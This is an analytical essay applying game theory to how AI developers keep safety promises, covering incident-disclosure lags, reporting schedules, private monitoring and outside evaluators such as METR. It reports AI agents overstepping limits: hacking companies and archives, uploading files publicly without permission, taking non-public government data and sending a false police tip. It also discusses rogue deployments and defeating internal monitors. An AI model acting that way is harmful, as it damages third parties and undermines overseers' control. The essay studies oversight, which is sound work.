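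The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) also lists a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and attempts to hack a Canadian archive. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported the Canadian attempts but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives dates for two cases in which OpenAI's models put files on the public internet without permission. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* reports that OpenAI's agents also obtained non-public bushfire data from a New South Wales government website, and that the company blamed the delay in reporting it on the amount of data it had to search.

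The table adds two gaps in reporting that the Midas Project raised.

| Event | When it happened or fell due | When outsiders learned | Lag | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months | OpenAI |
| Gemini Deep Think update without a new model card | 12 February 2026 | A week later | 7 days | Google, by releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro |
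| OpenAI agents share files over the public internet | April 2026 | 16 September | About 5 months | OpenAI |
| Attack on RubyGems | 11 May | 11 September | 123 days | Outside researchers |
| Gemini hacks three companies | May | 18 September | About 4 months | The Wall Street Journal |
| Attempts on the Canadian archive | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 123 and 111 days | Transluce |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September (agency), 24 September (public) | 84 and 98 days | OpenAI |
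| New South Wales bushfire data | June | Around early October | 3 to 4 months | OpenAI |
| Risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview | June | Still unpublished in November | More than 4 months | Nobody yet |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days | Hugging Face |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days | Anthropic |

The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the victim noticed it. When only the developer had the records, outsiders usually waited about three months or longer to find out.

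These figures probably understate the detection lags. The table omits undisclosed incidents, which may have the longest lags. The dates also mark the first visible harm, but a developer may have neglected a promised precaution for weeks before then.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November, one major release every two months. If each release made earlier breaches moot, a developer with g = 4 would comply only if the audience learned of a breach within about 2.5 months, and nearly all the lags in the table are longer. If a breach stays relevant for six months on average, the limit rises to about 7 months, and only the October 2025 case exceeds it. With g = 30 the limit falls to 1.6 months, again shorter than most of the lags. Whether delays of three to five months are too long to sustain a safety promise therefore depends mainly on how much a breach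 is worth and how long the audience remembers it, both of which are harder to observe than the lag.

Some delays in disclosure are tied directly to the release cycle. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out a process for disclosing cases in which its models behave against the company's intentions. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, the company conceded that it had often waited until it could collect several cases in one report or add them to a new model's system card. A case disclosed in a new model's system card reaches the public just as attention moves to that model.

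Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable, as do cases that affect third parties, which matter most to the audience. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* notes that the six reports OpenAI published with the framework left out the Medicare breach, which the company had known about for a month. The slow track would explain the omission.

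OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The review costs more than $500,000 a day and covers about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI has contacted more than 100 organisations, although TechCentral.ie notes that a notice does not necessarily mean agents compromised a system.

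### When the game may end soon

A lag does more damage if the developer expects its audience to lose the power to punish it. This could happen, for example, if its model gets so far ahead of rivals that customers and governments cannot do without it. The people running these companies consider the idea plausible. NDTV reports that executives who backed a slowdown in September cited the concern that AI systems could begin to improve on their own.

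If a developer expects the race to be settled in a year on average, and to be beyond punishment afterwards, the monthly rate rises by another 1/12. In the running example with a six-month cycle, the longest workable lag falls from 7.1 to 4.8 months. A breach may also help the developer win. If winning is worth 1,000, or 100 months of trust, and the breach adds half a percentage point to the monthly chance of winning, g rises from 4 to 9 and the longest workable lag falls further, to 2.9 months.

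A promise is harder to sustain when its end date is known than when it is uncertain. If breaches take three months to detect, a breach in the last three months can't be punished, so the promise fails in that period. Since developers expect this, the threat of ending cooperation can't deter breaches in the three months before, and the promise unravels backward in three-month steps, as in a game with a known last round.

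A stock-market listing can have a similar effect on a developer's owners. If a company skips a promised test four months before it lists and the news comes out a month after the listing, owners who sold at the listing got a price based on investors' belief that the company had kept its promise. The loss then falls on the new shareholders.

However, founders and early investors seldom sell everything at a listing, and the terms commonly bar them from selling for about six months, which is longer than most of the lags in the table. A listing may also lengthen their horizon. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect for years ahead, so news of a breach can cost shareholders in one day what they would otherwise lose slowly as revenue fell. Managers paid in shares would share that loss, unless they had already left. Buyers may also sue over a misleading prospectus. A listing therefore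 seems most likely to encourage breaches shortly before it happens, and only by owners who can sell soon after.

Long customer contracts tie revenue to the company instead of to a particular model, which should keep an old breach relevant for longer. They also delay punishment, because a customer in the middle of a three-year contract cannot easily leave. If the contracts end at evenly spread dates, customers have 18 months left on average, so a breach that takes three months to come out goes unpunished for about 21 months. In the running example, that delay is tolerable only if the breach stays relevant for about two years. A clause that lets customers cancel after a proven breach would bring the delay back to three months.

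## How often to report: continuous disclosure or periodic summaries

A developer's promise is weaker when the developer controls how long detection takes, because it keeps the gain from a breach until the breach is detected. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed in their 1991 paper on partnerships that a different kind of delay can sustain a promise that would otherwise fail. If nobody, including the developer, learns the signals until the end of a fixed period, false alarms do less damage to cooperation. Evidence too weak to sustain cooperation when revealed monthly can then be enough.

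### One punishment for several months

In the earlier case where no cooperation was possible (p = 0.10, q = 0.13 and ℓ = 1.3), an audience that judges every month would have to impose an average loss of 13.3 a month on a careful developer, but being trusted is worth only 10.

Now suppose that the audience receives the results every two months and punishes the developer only if both months had an alarm. For a careful developer, the probability of this is 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01. A breach in either month raises it to 0.013, which is again 1.3 times as high. An average loss of 13.3 per review therefore deters a breach in either month, because a breach increases that loss by 30 per cent, or 4, and so cancels the gain. The developer pays 13.3 every two months instead of every month, and it earns 20 in that time, so its average payoff is about 3.3 a month. With a review every four months it is about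 6.7. If a developer is patient enough, its best average payoff with a review every t months is

**π − g / (t(ℓ − 1)).**

Breaching in both months doesn't help the developer. It would gain 8, but the probability of two alarms would rise to 0.0169, raising its expected loss by 9.2.

The developer has to be very patient, however, because the punishment is rare and must therefore be large. If alarms are common, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.65, the two-month rule needs a monthly δ of at least about 0.95. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.13, alarms seldom occur in both months, and a breach adds only 0.003 to the probability of punishment. The rule then needs a δ of at least about 0.9975, equivalent to an interest rate of 3 per cent a year.

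Longer reviews of this kind soon require unrealistic patience. *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) gives an example in which players in a laboratory game wait three seconds for 20 signals and punish only if all 20 are bad. For this to work, the players would have to expect the game to last more than 1,000 years. The paper recommends a milder rule, which punishes when the number of bad signals passes a cut-off. The table applies both kinds of rule to the rare alarms, with p = 0.10 and q = 0.13.

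| When the audience reviews | What it punishes | Best average payoff | Lowest monthly δ | Highest yearly interest rate at which it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | Any alarm | None possible | None | None |
| Every 2 months | Alarms in both months | 3.3 | 0.9975 | 3 per cent |
| Every 4 months | Alarms in all four months | 6.7 | 0.99995 | 0.06 per cent |
| Every year | Alarms in at least 3 months | 4.0 | 0.994 | 7 per cent |
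| Every year | Alarms in at least 4 months | 5.9 | 0.997 | 4 per cent |

A yearly review with a cut-off of three does better than the two-month rule on both counts, but a developer whose investors expect 15 per cent a year would still breach under every rule in the table. A fast release cycle is a bigger obstacle. A six-month cycle gives an effective monthly δ of about 0.85, which is too low even for the two-month rule with common alarms.

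### Who must not see the marks

The scheme also fails if the developer sees the signals as they arrive. Under the two-month rule, 90 per cent of careful developers have no alarm in the first month. A developer that knows it had none can breach in the second month without risk, because it can no longer reach two alarms. Under the yearly rule with a cut-off of four, a developer with no alarm in the first nine months can breach without risk in the last three. About 39 per cent of careful developers would be in that position. Deterring an informed developer requires each month's alarm to reduce its payoff enough on its own, whatever the record so far. The average loss is then 13.3 a month again, and cooperation is impossible.

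This condition excludes most of the evidence about AI developers, including incident logs, internal evaluations, staff reports and the written reasoning of models under test, because the company sees all of these first. Anthropic's latest policy includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would collect logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search them for problems. This monitoring would probably make Anthropic safer, but it would also let the company see the evidence about its own conduct sooner.

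An outside tester could meet the condition by creating its own signals. For example, it could plant harmless but forbidden requests in a developer's internal traffic at random times, record whether the developer's monitoring reacted as promised, and publish the results once a year. This would require that the developer's staff could not tell planted requests from real ones, and that the tester did not show them drafts or ask them to explain a poor result before the year ended. Rahman (2014) analysed a similar arrangement in theory in *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree*. A mediator scores the players, partly from what they secretly observe about one another, and uses the scores only at the end of each block of time. Patient players can then get very close to full cooperation.

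People may not respond to delay as the theory predicts. Evdokimov and Rahman had 248 students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with a noisy signal of whether both were cooperating. Some pairs saw the signal in real time, and others saw it only at the end of each 15-second block. In theory, delay should have let the players earn almost 15 points per period each instead of at most 10. But delay lowered earnings and cut the cooperation rate by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 56 per cent. Lower cooperation at the start of each match largely explains the effect, so the delay seems to have discouraged players before any signal could have mattered. Anonymous students in matches lasting a minute or two are a poor model of a company's customers, but customers may also be reluctant to trust a developer when they won't see the results for a year.

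### Incidents, achievements and moving scores

How quickly an audience should react also depends on the kind of signal it receives. An incident is bad news, which arrives more often when the developer breaches. If the audience reacts to incidents daily instead of monthly, the earlier probabilities of 0.10 without a breach and 0.30 with one fall to about 0.003 and 0.01. An incident is still about three times as likely after a breach, so the audience loses almost nothing by reacting quickly.

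An achievement is good news, which arrives more often when the developer complies. The audience can punish only its absence, which is weak evidence of a breach over a short period. Suppose a developer reaches a milestone in 30 per cent of months if it keeps its promise to fund safety research, and in 10 per cent if it breaks it. A month without a milestone then has a probability of 0.7 if the developer complies and 0.9 if it breaches, so ℓ is about 1.3, too low to sustain the promise. For a single day, ℓ is less than 1.01. For a quarter, the probabilities are 0.34 and 0.73, so ℓ is 2.1 and the best average payoff is 6.4, provided that the developer can change its conduct only once a quarter. That condition is plausible for a promise to staff a research team, but much less so for a promise to run a monitor, which an engineer can switch off in minutes.

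Anthropic mostly announces successes under its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company will grade itself on. In April 2026 it announced that it had achieved two of the goals, one by launching ambitious research projects and the other by completing an internal report on its safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company describes the goals as "no hard commitments" but says that falling short would reflect poorly on it. An audience would learn little from a month without such an announcement but considerably more from a year without one.

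Other signals, such as the share of an AI agent's actions that a monitor flags, change continuously by small amounts, mostly at random. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that with signals like these, two firms cannot collude at all if they can react to them quickly and the price depends only on their total output. The result is surprising because frequent data and quick reactions would help a cartel that could see cheating exactly.

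Over a month, many random movements cancel out, while the effect of steady cheating accumulates. Over an hour, random movements hide the effect of cheating. A firm that cheats for an hour also gains less than one that cheats for a month, so a smaller punishment will do, but the cost of false alarms doesn't shrink as fast as the gains from colluding. Rahman explains in *The Power of Communication* that the benefit of collusion in each period is proportional to the length of the period, and the cost of punishment to its square root. If the firms react a hundred times as often, the benefit per period falls to a hundredth but the cost only to a tenth, so at some speed the cost exceeds the benefit.

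The same thing happens to a single developer in the running example. Suppose its monthly δ is 0.9, and a breach lowers its monthly score by one standard deviation, the typical size of the score's random movement. If customers check the score once a month and leave when it falls below a well-chosen cut-off, the developer's average payoff is 9.6. The payoff drops to 8.6 if they do this every week and to about 4 if they do it every day. If they do it every hour, they can't sustain the promise.

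Customers could look at the score every hour and still judge the developer once a month, but this works only if the developer cannot see the score. Otherwise it will reduce its effort after a good fortnight. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that the problem is worse between rivals. A firm that overproduces early in the month expects its competitor to notice the falling price and cut output to prevent a price war, so the firm bears only part of the cost of cheating. Payments between the firms don't solve this, because the price doesn't show which one cheated. The lysine cartel avoided two of these conditions by collecting each company's sales once a month, so its figures arrived infrequently and could show which company had oversold.

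Rahman answers that the impossibility of collusion depends on how the firms communicate. Even when prices move continuously and firms react quickly, they can collude if they monitor one another secretly or coordinate infrequently, and a trade association could mediate. An industry body could play a similar role for AI developers by collecting data from them and reporting at long intervals.

A live public dashboard of safety scores would be close to the worst case in the theory if customers could switch providers the same day. A live list of incidents doesn't have this problem, because each incident is just as informative however quickly customers respond.

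### Testing before punishing

Audiences need a rule for deciding when enough evidence of a breach has accumulated. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) took such rules from statistics in *Test-then-Punish*. In their model, players agree to mix their actions in certain proportions, and each sees the others' actions but not whether they kept to those proportions. The players cooperate until a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is complying, and then they punish permanently. A developer's promise that staff will read a random tenth of all transcripts is similar, because one unread transcript proves nothing but a long enough run of them suggests a breach.

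In one version, the players update the test after every round and keep the probability of ever punishing an innocent player below a limit they set in advance. An audience could apply this to an alarm that sounds in a given month with probability 0.10 if the developer is careful and 0.30 if it breaches. It would start with a score of 1, multiply it by 3 after each month with an alarm and by 7/9 after each quiet month, and withdraw its trust if the score ever reached 20. A careful developer would then have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever losing that trust. A developer that breached every month would be caught after about 20 months on average, or after more than 50 years if a breach raised the alarm probability only to 0.13.

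The time a test takes delays detection like any other lag. A twenty-month test is too long if a breach stops mattering after a year on average, but roughly tolerable if it stops mattering after two.

This version deters only players who cheat at a steady rate. A developer could wait until it had a good record before cheating. At the start, three alarms in a row would bring the audience's score to 20, but after ten quiet months it would take six. In the other version, the players divide time into blocks and run a separate test on each, which deters any pattern of cheating. But every new block adds another chance of punishing someone by mistake, and the players can no longer limit that risk over the whole game.

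### The rhythms developers follow

California's SB 53 created several reporting rhythms, which run alongside those that developers chose for themselves.

| Report | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| System card, or SB 53 transparency report | At a model's release | The public |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Every three to six months | The public, with some redactions |
| OpenAI's reports of misaligned behaviour | Within 6 or 12 business days for simpler cases, with no deadline for complex ones | The public |
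| SB 53 report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same office, in confidence |
| State summary of incidents | Every year from January 2027 | Anonymised and combined for wider use |

A developer can use its system card to meet the transparency report requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis of the bill gives the 15-day limit for incident reports. Each report must include the incident's date, a short description, why it counts as critical, and whether it involved internal use, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. Developers have more discretion over the quarterly summaries, since they may propose their own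 "reasonable schedule" by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

Developers compile all but the last report in the table from their own records, so they know the contents first. These reports therefore cannot reduce the losses from false alarms in the way Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce described. A quarterly summary may still be convenient for a regulator with few staff, and a fixed due date makes a missing report easy to notice. But those benefits come from the regular schedule, and waiting for the summary does not strengthen the developer's incentive to comply.

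The state's yearly summary does even less to deter a breach because it is anonymised, so the audience cannot tell which developer to punish. It could still help customers estimate p and q more accurately if it showed how often incidents occur across the industry.

System cards have no fixed due date, since the developer chooses when to release a model. Risk Reports are published regularly, whether or not there is a release, but Anthropic describes them as covering the safety profile of its models "at the time of publication". A report that covers only that moment mainly gives a developer a reason to be careful shortly before it is due. To deter breaches throughout the period, a report should also cover the months since the last one, for instance by stating how many days a promised monitor was switched off.

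Ball (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, considers an employer who pays to inspect a worker on a long project. Periodic inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones if it mainly delays breakdowns. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, find that regular reviews suit a regulator that mainly wants information, while random ones suit a regulator that mainly wants to motivate the firm. Most safety promises are meant to prevent breakdowns, so predictable reports seem better suited to informing outsiders than to keeping a developer careful.

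Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The trust could request a review when the company doesn't expect one, but reviewing a finished report is a much weaker check than inspecting the logs unannounced.

Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, reach a different conclusion about timing because they also consider how to get the inspected party to admit its own failures. In their model, the inspector does best by inspecting on a regular cycle and suspending inspections while the inspected party reports that it is not complying. A developer that admitted a gap in its safeguards would get some relief from inspection while it closed the gap, so it would have a reason to report the gap early.

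### Warnings that cannot wait

Third parties need to hear about some incidents at once to protect themselves. OpenAI knew of the Australian Medicare portal breach for at least four weeks before it told the agency, and anyone else who found the same flaw in that time could have used it. By contrast, OpenAI's report to JFrog about flaws in Artifactory allowed JFrog to fix them for all its customers.

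The theory of delayed signals doesn't justify holding back such a warning, because delay stops helping once the developer itself knows. A better objection to prompt warnings is that customers may punish a developer on the day of the news, before anyone knows whether it was careless. To avoid this, a developer could warn those affected within a day or two, and customers could wait for the logs and staff messages before deciding whether to leave. Waiting would then give customers better evidence, regardless of who saw it first.

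The need for prompt warnings also limits what an outside tester can do if it keeps its scores sealed until the end of the year. A tester who found that a developer had left a dangerous model without any monitoring could hardly keep that secret for so long. But if the tester promised to report serious dangers immediately, the developer could infer from each week without a report that its scores so far were not disastrous, and it could relax a little. Sealed scores therefore suit lapses that are too small to harm anyone within the year, such as a skipped sign-off or a log that staff failed to review.

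## Signals that only some people see: evaluators, government testers and employees

An outside tester that keeps its scores sealed for a year knows something the developer's customers do not. Economists use the term private monitoring for situations where parties see different noisy signals and none knows what the others saw. The threat of punishment that keeps the developer honest can then fail even when every tester has good information, because no tester can count on the others to act.

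### Why a lone observer does nothing

Suppose two testers, A and B, check the same developer. Each month, each tester independently sees an alarm with probability 0.10 if the developer complies and 0.30 if it breaches, then decides whether to keep vouching for the developer. A tester who vouches gets a payoff of 1 if the other also vouches, and −1 if the other has withdrawn, because the developer is then losing the trust that gave it a reason to be careful. A tester who withdraws gets 0.

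The testers agree that each will withdraw after an alarm. If the agreement works, the developer complies, so when A sees an alarm in the first month, it knows the alarm is false. The chance that B also saw one is still 10 per cent. Vouching is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so A ignores the alarm, and B would do the same. The developer can predict this, so it breaches.

If the alarm had been public, A would have known that B had seen it and was about to withdraw. Vouching would then have been worth −1 to A, so A would have left. For the same reason, the firms in Green and Porter's cartel start a price war even though they know that no one has cheated.

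Some initial suspicion doesn't help much. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer is breaching, seeing an alarm raises that estimate to 43 per cent, but raises A's estimate of the chance that B also saw one to only 19 per cent. In 1991 Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general result of this kind for the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Heller (2017) recounts in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*. If the players' signals are independent once their conduct is fixed, and the players neither randomise nor react to parts of the past that no longer affect payoffs, the only equilibrium is to breach in every round.

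### Ways to make private signals count

Much of the trouble arises because the two testers' errors are independent. If they examined the same logs with similar tools, an alarm for A might mean a 90 per cent chance of an alarm for B. Vouching would then be worth −0.8, and A would withdraw. In the example, A breaks even when there is a 50 per cent chance that B saw the alarm too. Heller credits Mailath and Morris with showing that cooperation under public signals survives when private signals are almost perfectly correlated, provided that the players look back over only a limited number of periods. Testers who see nearly the same thing can act together, but the second one adds little information.

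Another remedy is for each player to randomise its responses so that the other is always indifferent between complying and breaching, as in Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki's *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002). Neither player then needs to guess what the other has seen, so economists call these equilibria belief-free.

Suppose two rival developers face π = 10, g = 4 and δ = 0.9, and one that complies while the other breaches loses 4. Each sees the other's conduct correctly 99 per cent of the time. After a good signal a developer complies, and after a bad one it breaches with probability 0.324. A developer that breaches gains 4 this month but raises the probability that its rival sees a bad signal by 0.98. A breach by the rival next month would lower its payoff by 14, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 14 × 0.98 × 0.324, or about 4. The gain and the expected loss are therefore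 equal, whatever either developer has seen before. Each developer earns about 9.95 a month.

The rule depends on nearly perfect monitoring. With alarm probabilities of 0.10 and 0.30, it would require a developer to breach with probability 1.6 after a bad signal, which is impossible. *The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski, 2006) extends the result from the Prisoner's Dilemma to almost all finite games, with any number of players. The players need not talk or see correlated signals, but they must be very patient and almost never mistake what the others did, and few outsiders can see an AI developer's conduct that accurately.

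Heller adds a second difficulty, which is that belief-free players are indifferent and so have no positive reason to punish or to comply. If a few players breach whenever breaching is no worse for them, they do better than the rest, and the population drifts towards permanent breach. He also cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which people retaliated more severely when their signals were more accurate, contrary to what these equilibria predict.

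If testers A and B publicly announced their signals each month, customers could choose to act only when both reported an alarm, which happens with probability 0.01 if the developer complies and 0.09 if it breaches. The likelihood ratio would be 9. The developer's best average payoff would be 9.5, compared with 8 for a single public alarm, but δ would have to be at least 0.84 instead of 0.71.

The testers must want to report honestly, however. In Michihiro Kandori and Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998), a player's report changes only the other players' future payoffs, so no player gains by lying. The main result requires patience and at least three players, and for any two players, the others' signals must give statistical evidence of whether either breached and which one did. In Olivier Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*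 (1998), players save up their signals and reveal them at intervals. This reduces the losses from false alarms for the same reason as in Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's partnerships, and those losses almost vanish for patient players and a broad class of signals.

In these equilibria players gain nothing from telling the truth either. Communication can work better if the signals are correlated in the right way. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, study firms that see neither their rivals' prices nor their rivals' sales. At a given level of patience, and under conditions the paper identifies, the firms can collude almost perfectly if they exchange unverifiable sales reports. Without such reports, every equilibrium falls short of perfect collusion by a definite margin. The key condition is that the firms' sales are correlated when they charge similar prices and much less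 so when one of them secretly undercuts the others.

In a simplified version, each of two firms has high or low sales. Their sales match in 90 per cent of months if both keep to the agreement and in 50 per cent if one cheats. The firms announce their sales every month and treat a mismatch as an alarm. A firm that keeps to the agreement reports truthfully because the truth has the best chance of matching. A firm that cheats doesn't know what the other will report, so no lie can raise its chance of a match above 50 per cent. The probability of an alarm is therefore 0.10 if both comply and 0.50 if one cheats, and the best average payoff is 9.

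Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, generalise the negative half of the argument, showing that players who cannot talk earn no more than they could in an approximation of a single round. How close that approximation is depends on the players' patience and the quality of monitoring. Awaya (2021), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, builds a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can cooperate only if they talk.

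An evaluator that plants forbidden requests in a developer's traffic could use the same method by requiring the developer to list the requests its monitor flagged. The list would closely match the evaluator's record if the monitor was working, but a developer that had switched its monitor off would have to guess, provided the list was due before it could scan the logs.

### What METR may publish

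METR's dealings with developers come closest to this kind of announcement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, which customers had no way to learn for themselves.

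No company had the right to approve the report, but any of them could have left the pilot silently before agreeing to the release of its information. METR also let them redact or anonymise non-public details, and marked only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An audience cannot easily punish one developer for a finding that covers four, or for a report that an unnamed AI company had an incident.

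A company's absence from the report is less informative if developers can withdraw without the audience knowing they took part. Suppose an evaluator finds a bad sign at 10 per cent of careful developers and 30 per cent of careless ones, and that every developer with a bad sign withdraws. If the audience knows who took part, a withdrawal is as informative as a published alarm, with a likelihood ratio of ℓ = 3. If it doesn't, and for innocent reasons half of each group never takes part, 55 per cent of careful developers and 65 per cent of careless ones will be missing from the report. Then ℓ is about 1.2, below the 1.4 needed for any cooperation in the running example.

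METR's confidentiality rules make its silence hard to interpret. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) lists "Confirming we don't have access to something" as an easy mistake to make, because it reveals information by exclusion. Only the researchers directly involved learn about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules protect developers from suspicion when METR is busy with other work, but they also mean that nobody can treat a missing METR review as a warning sign unless the developer announced the review beforehand.

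Reviews of published documents avoid this problem, because everyone can see that the document exists. In May 2026 METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, objecting to a staff survey with a small sample and finding that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had automated any key domain. METR used similar evidence when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator's verdict therefore overlaps with what the public can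 already see, and readers who count the two as separate evidence will be overconfident.

The next review depended more on private evidence. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public version could not have reached that judgement, and they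 had to wait until 5 November for it.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

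That loss depends on how good the evaluator's judgement is. Suppose an evaluator announces that a threshold has been crossed 80 per cent of the time when it has been and 20 per cent of the time when it has not, so that ℓ is 4. If other experts could read the evidence and catch half of the errors, ℓ would rise to 9. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued before either publication, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for this kind of trust. Auditors have no agreed test to apply because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and standards cannot develop if outsiders must rely on judgements they cannot check.

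The terms vary considerably between evaluators. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had company computers, office space and internal access at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. McCandlish describes the November assessment as separate from this arrangement, which has stricter limits on redaction. In the month METR published its assessment, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms.

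| Arrangement | What the evaluator may see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | Internal models and non-public information | No company could block it, but each could redact its own information or leave silently |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Internal data, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |
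| METR staff inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may publicly dispute |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | Material for a chapter of the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve publication |
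| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR's *Featured Research* page says METR goes further and takes no payment for this work, although companies supply access and computing tokens. Donors pay for the rest, and in August METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's funding therefore comes close to meeting Kandori and Matsushima's condition that a report should not affect the reporter's own future.

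METR depends on developers for access. It says that its need for strong working relationships influenced the design of the pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Suppose access for the next year is worth 10 units to an evaluator, and publishing a critical finding raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. The evaluator will then publish only if doing so is worth at least 2 units to it for other reasons. A fixed term of access that the developer could not cut short would remove this risk until renewal. An evaluator also has a reputation to protect, because developers invite evaluators partly so that people will believe them, and an evaluator known for leaving out bad news cannot make a developer more believable.

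### Would publication rights close the door?

If evaluators have the right to publish, developers may not invite them, which would leave the public with less information than a censored report would. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. METR offered the silent exit in its pilot to protect its relationships with the companies, and the METR investigators who went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack admitted to a similar worry.

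The record so far suggests the opposite, though it is short. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access five months after METR published its criticism of the February report. OpenAI signed with METR less than three months after the investigation of the attack. METR staff also spent three weeks trying to defeat the internal monitoring at each company, and METR's *Updates* reports that they found novel vulnerabilities in both. However, both companies had promised embedded evaluators in September, under pressure from the summer's incidents, and they might be less willing to grant access in a year without such incidents.

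Careful developers may refuse an evaluator to protect trade secrets. A narrow right to redact those secrets removes that reason, so a refusal becomes stronger evidence of carelessness. Suppose 40 per cent of careful developers and 90 per cent of careless ones would refuse an evaluator who could publish everything. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in favour of carelessness. If developers may redact their secrets, perhaps only 10 per cent of careful ones still refuse. The ratio then rises to 9, as long as careless developers refuse as often as before.

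A broad right to redact has the opposite effect, since a careless developer can accept the evaluator and then delete any damaging findings. The most valuable clauses therefore let METR dispute a redaction in public and stop OpenAI from requesting one simply because a finding is unfavourable. A developer must also be unable to hide that it refused an evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this puts the evaluators' independence in question.

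### Government testers

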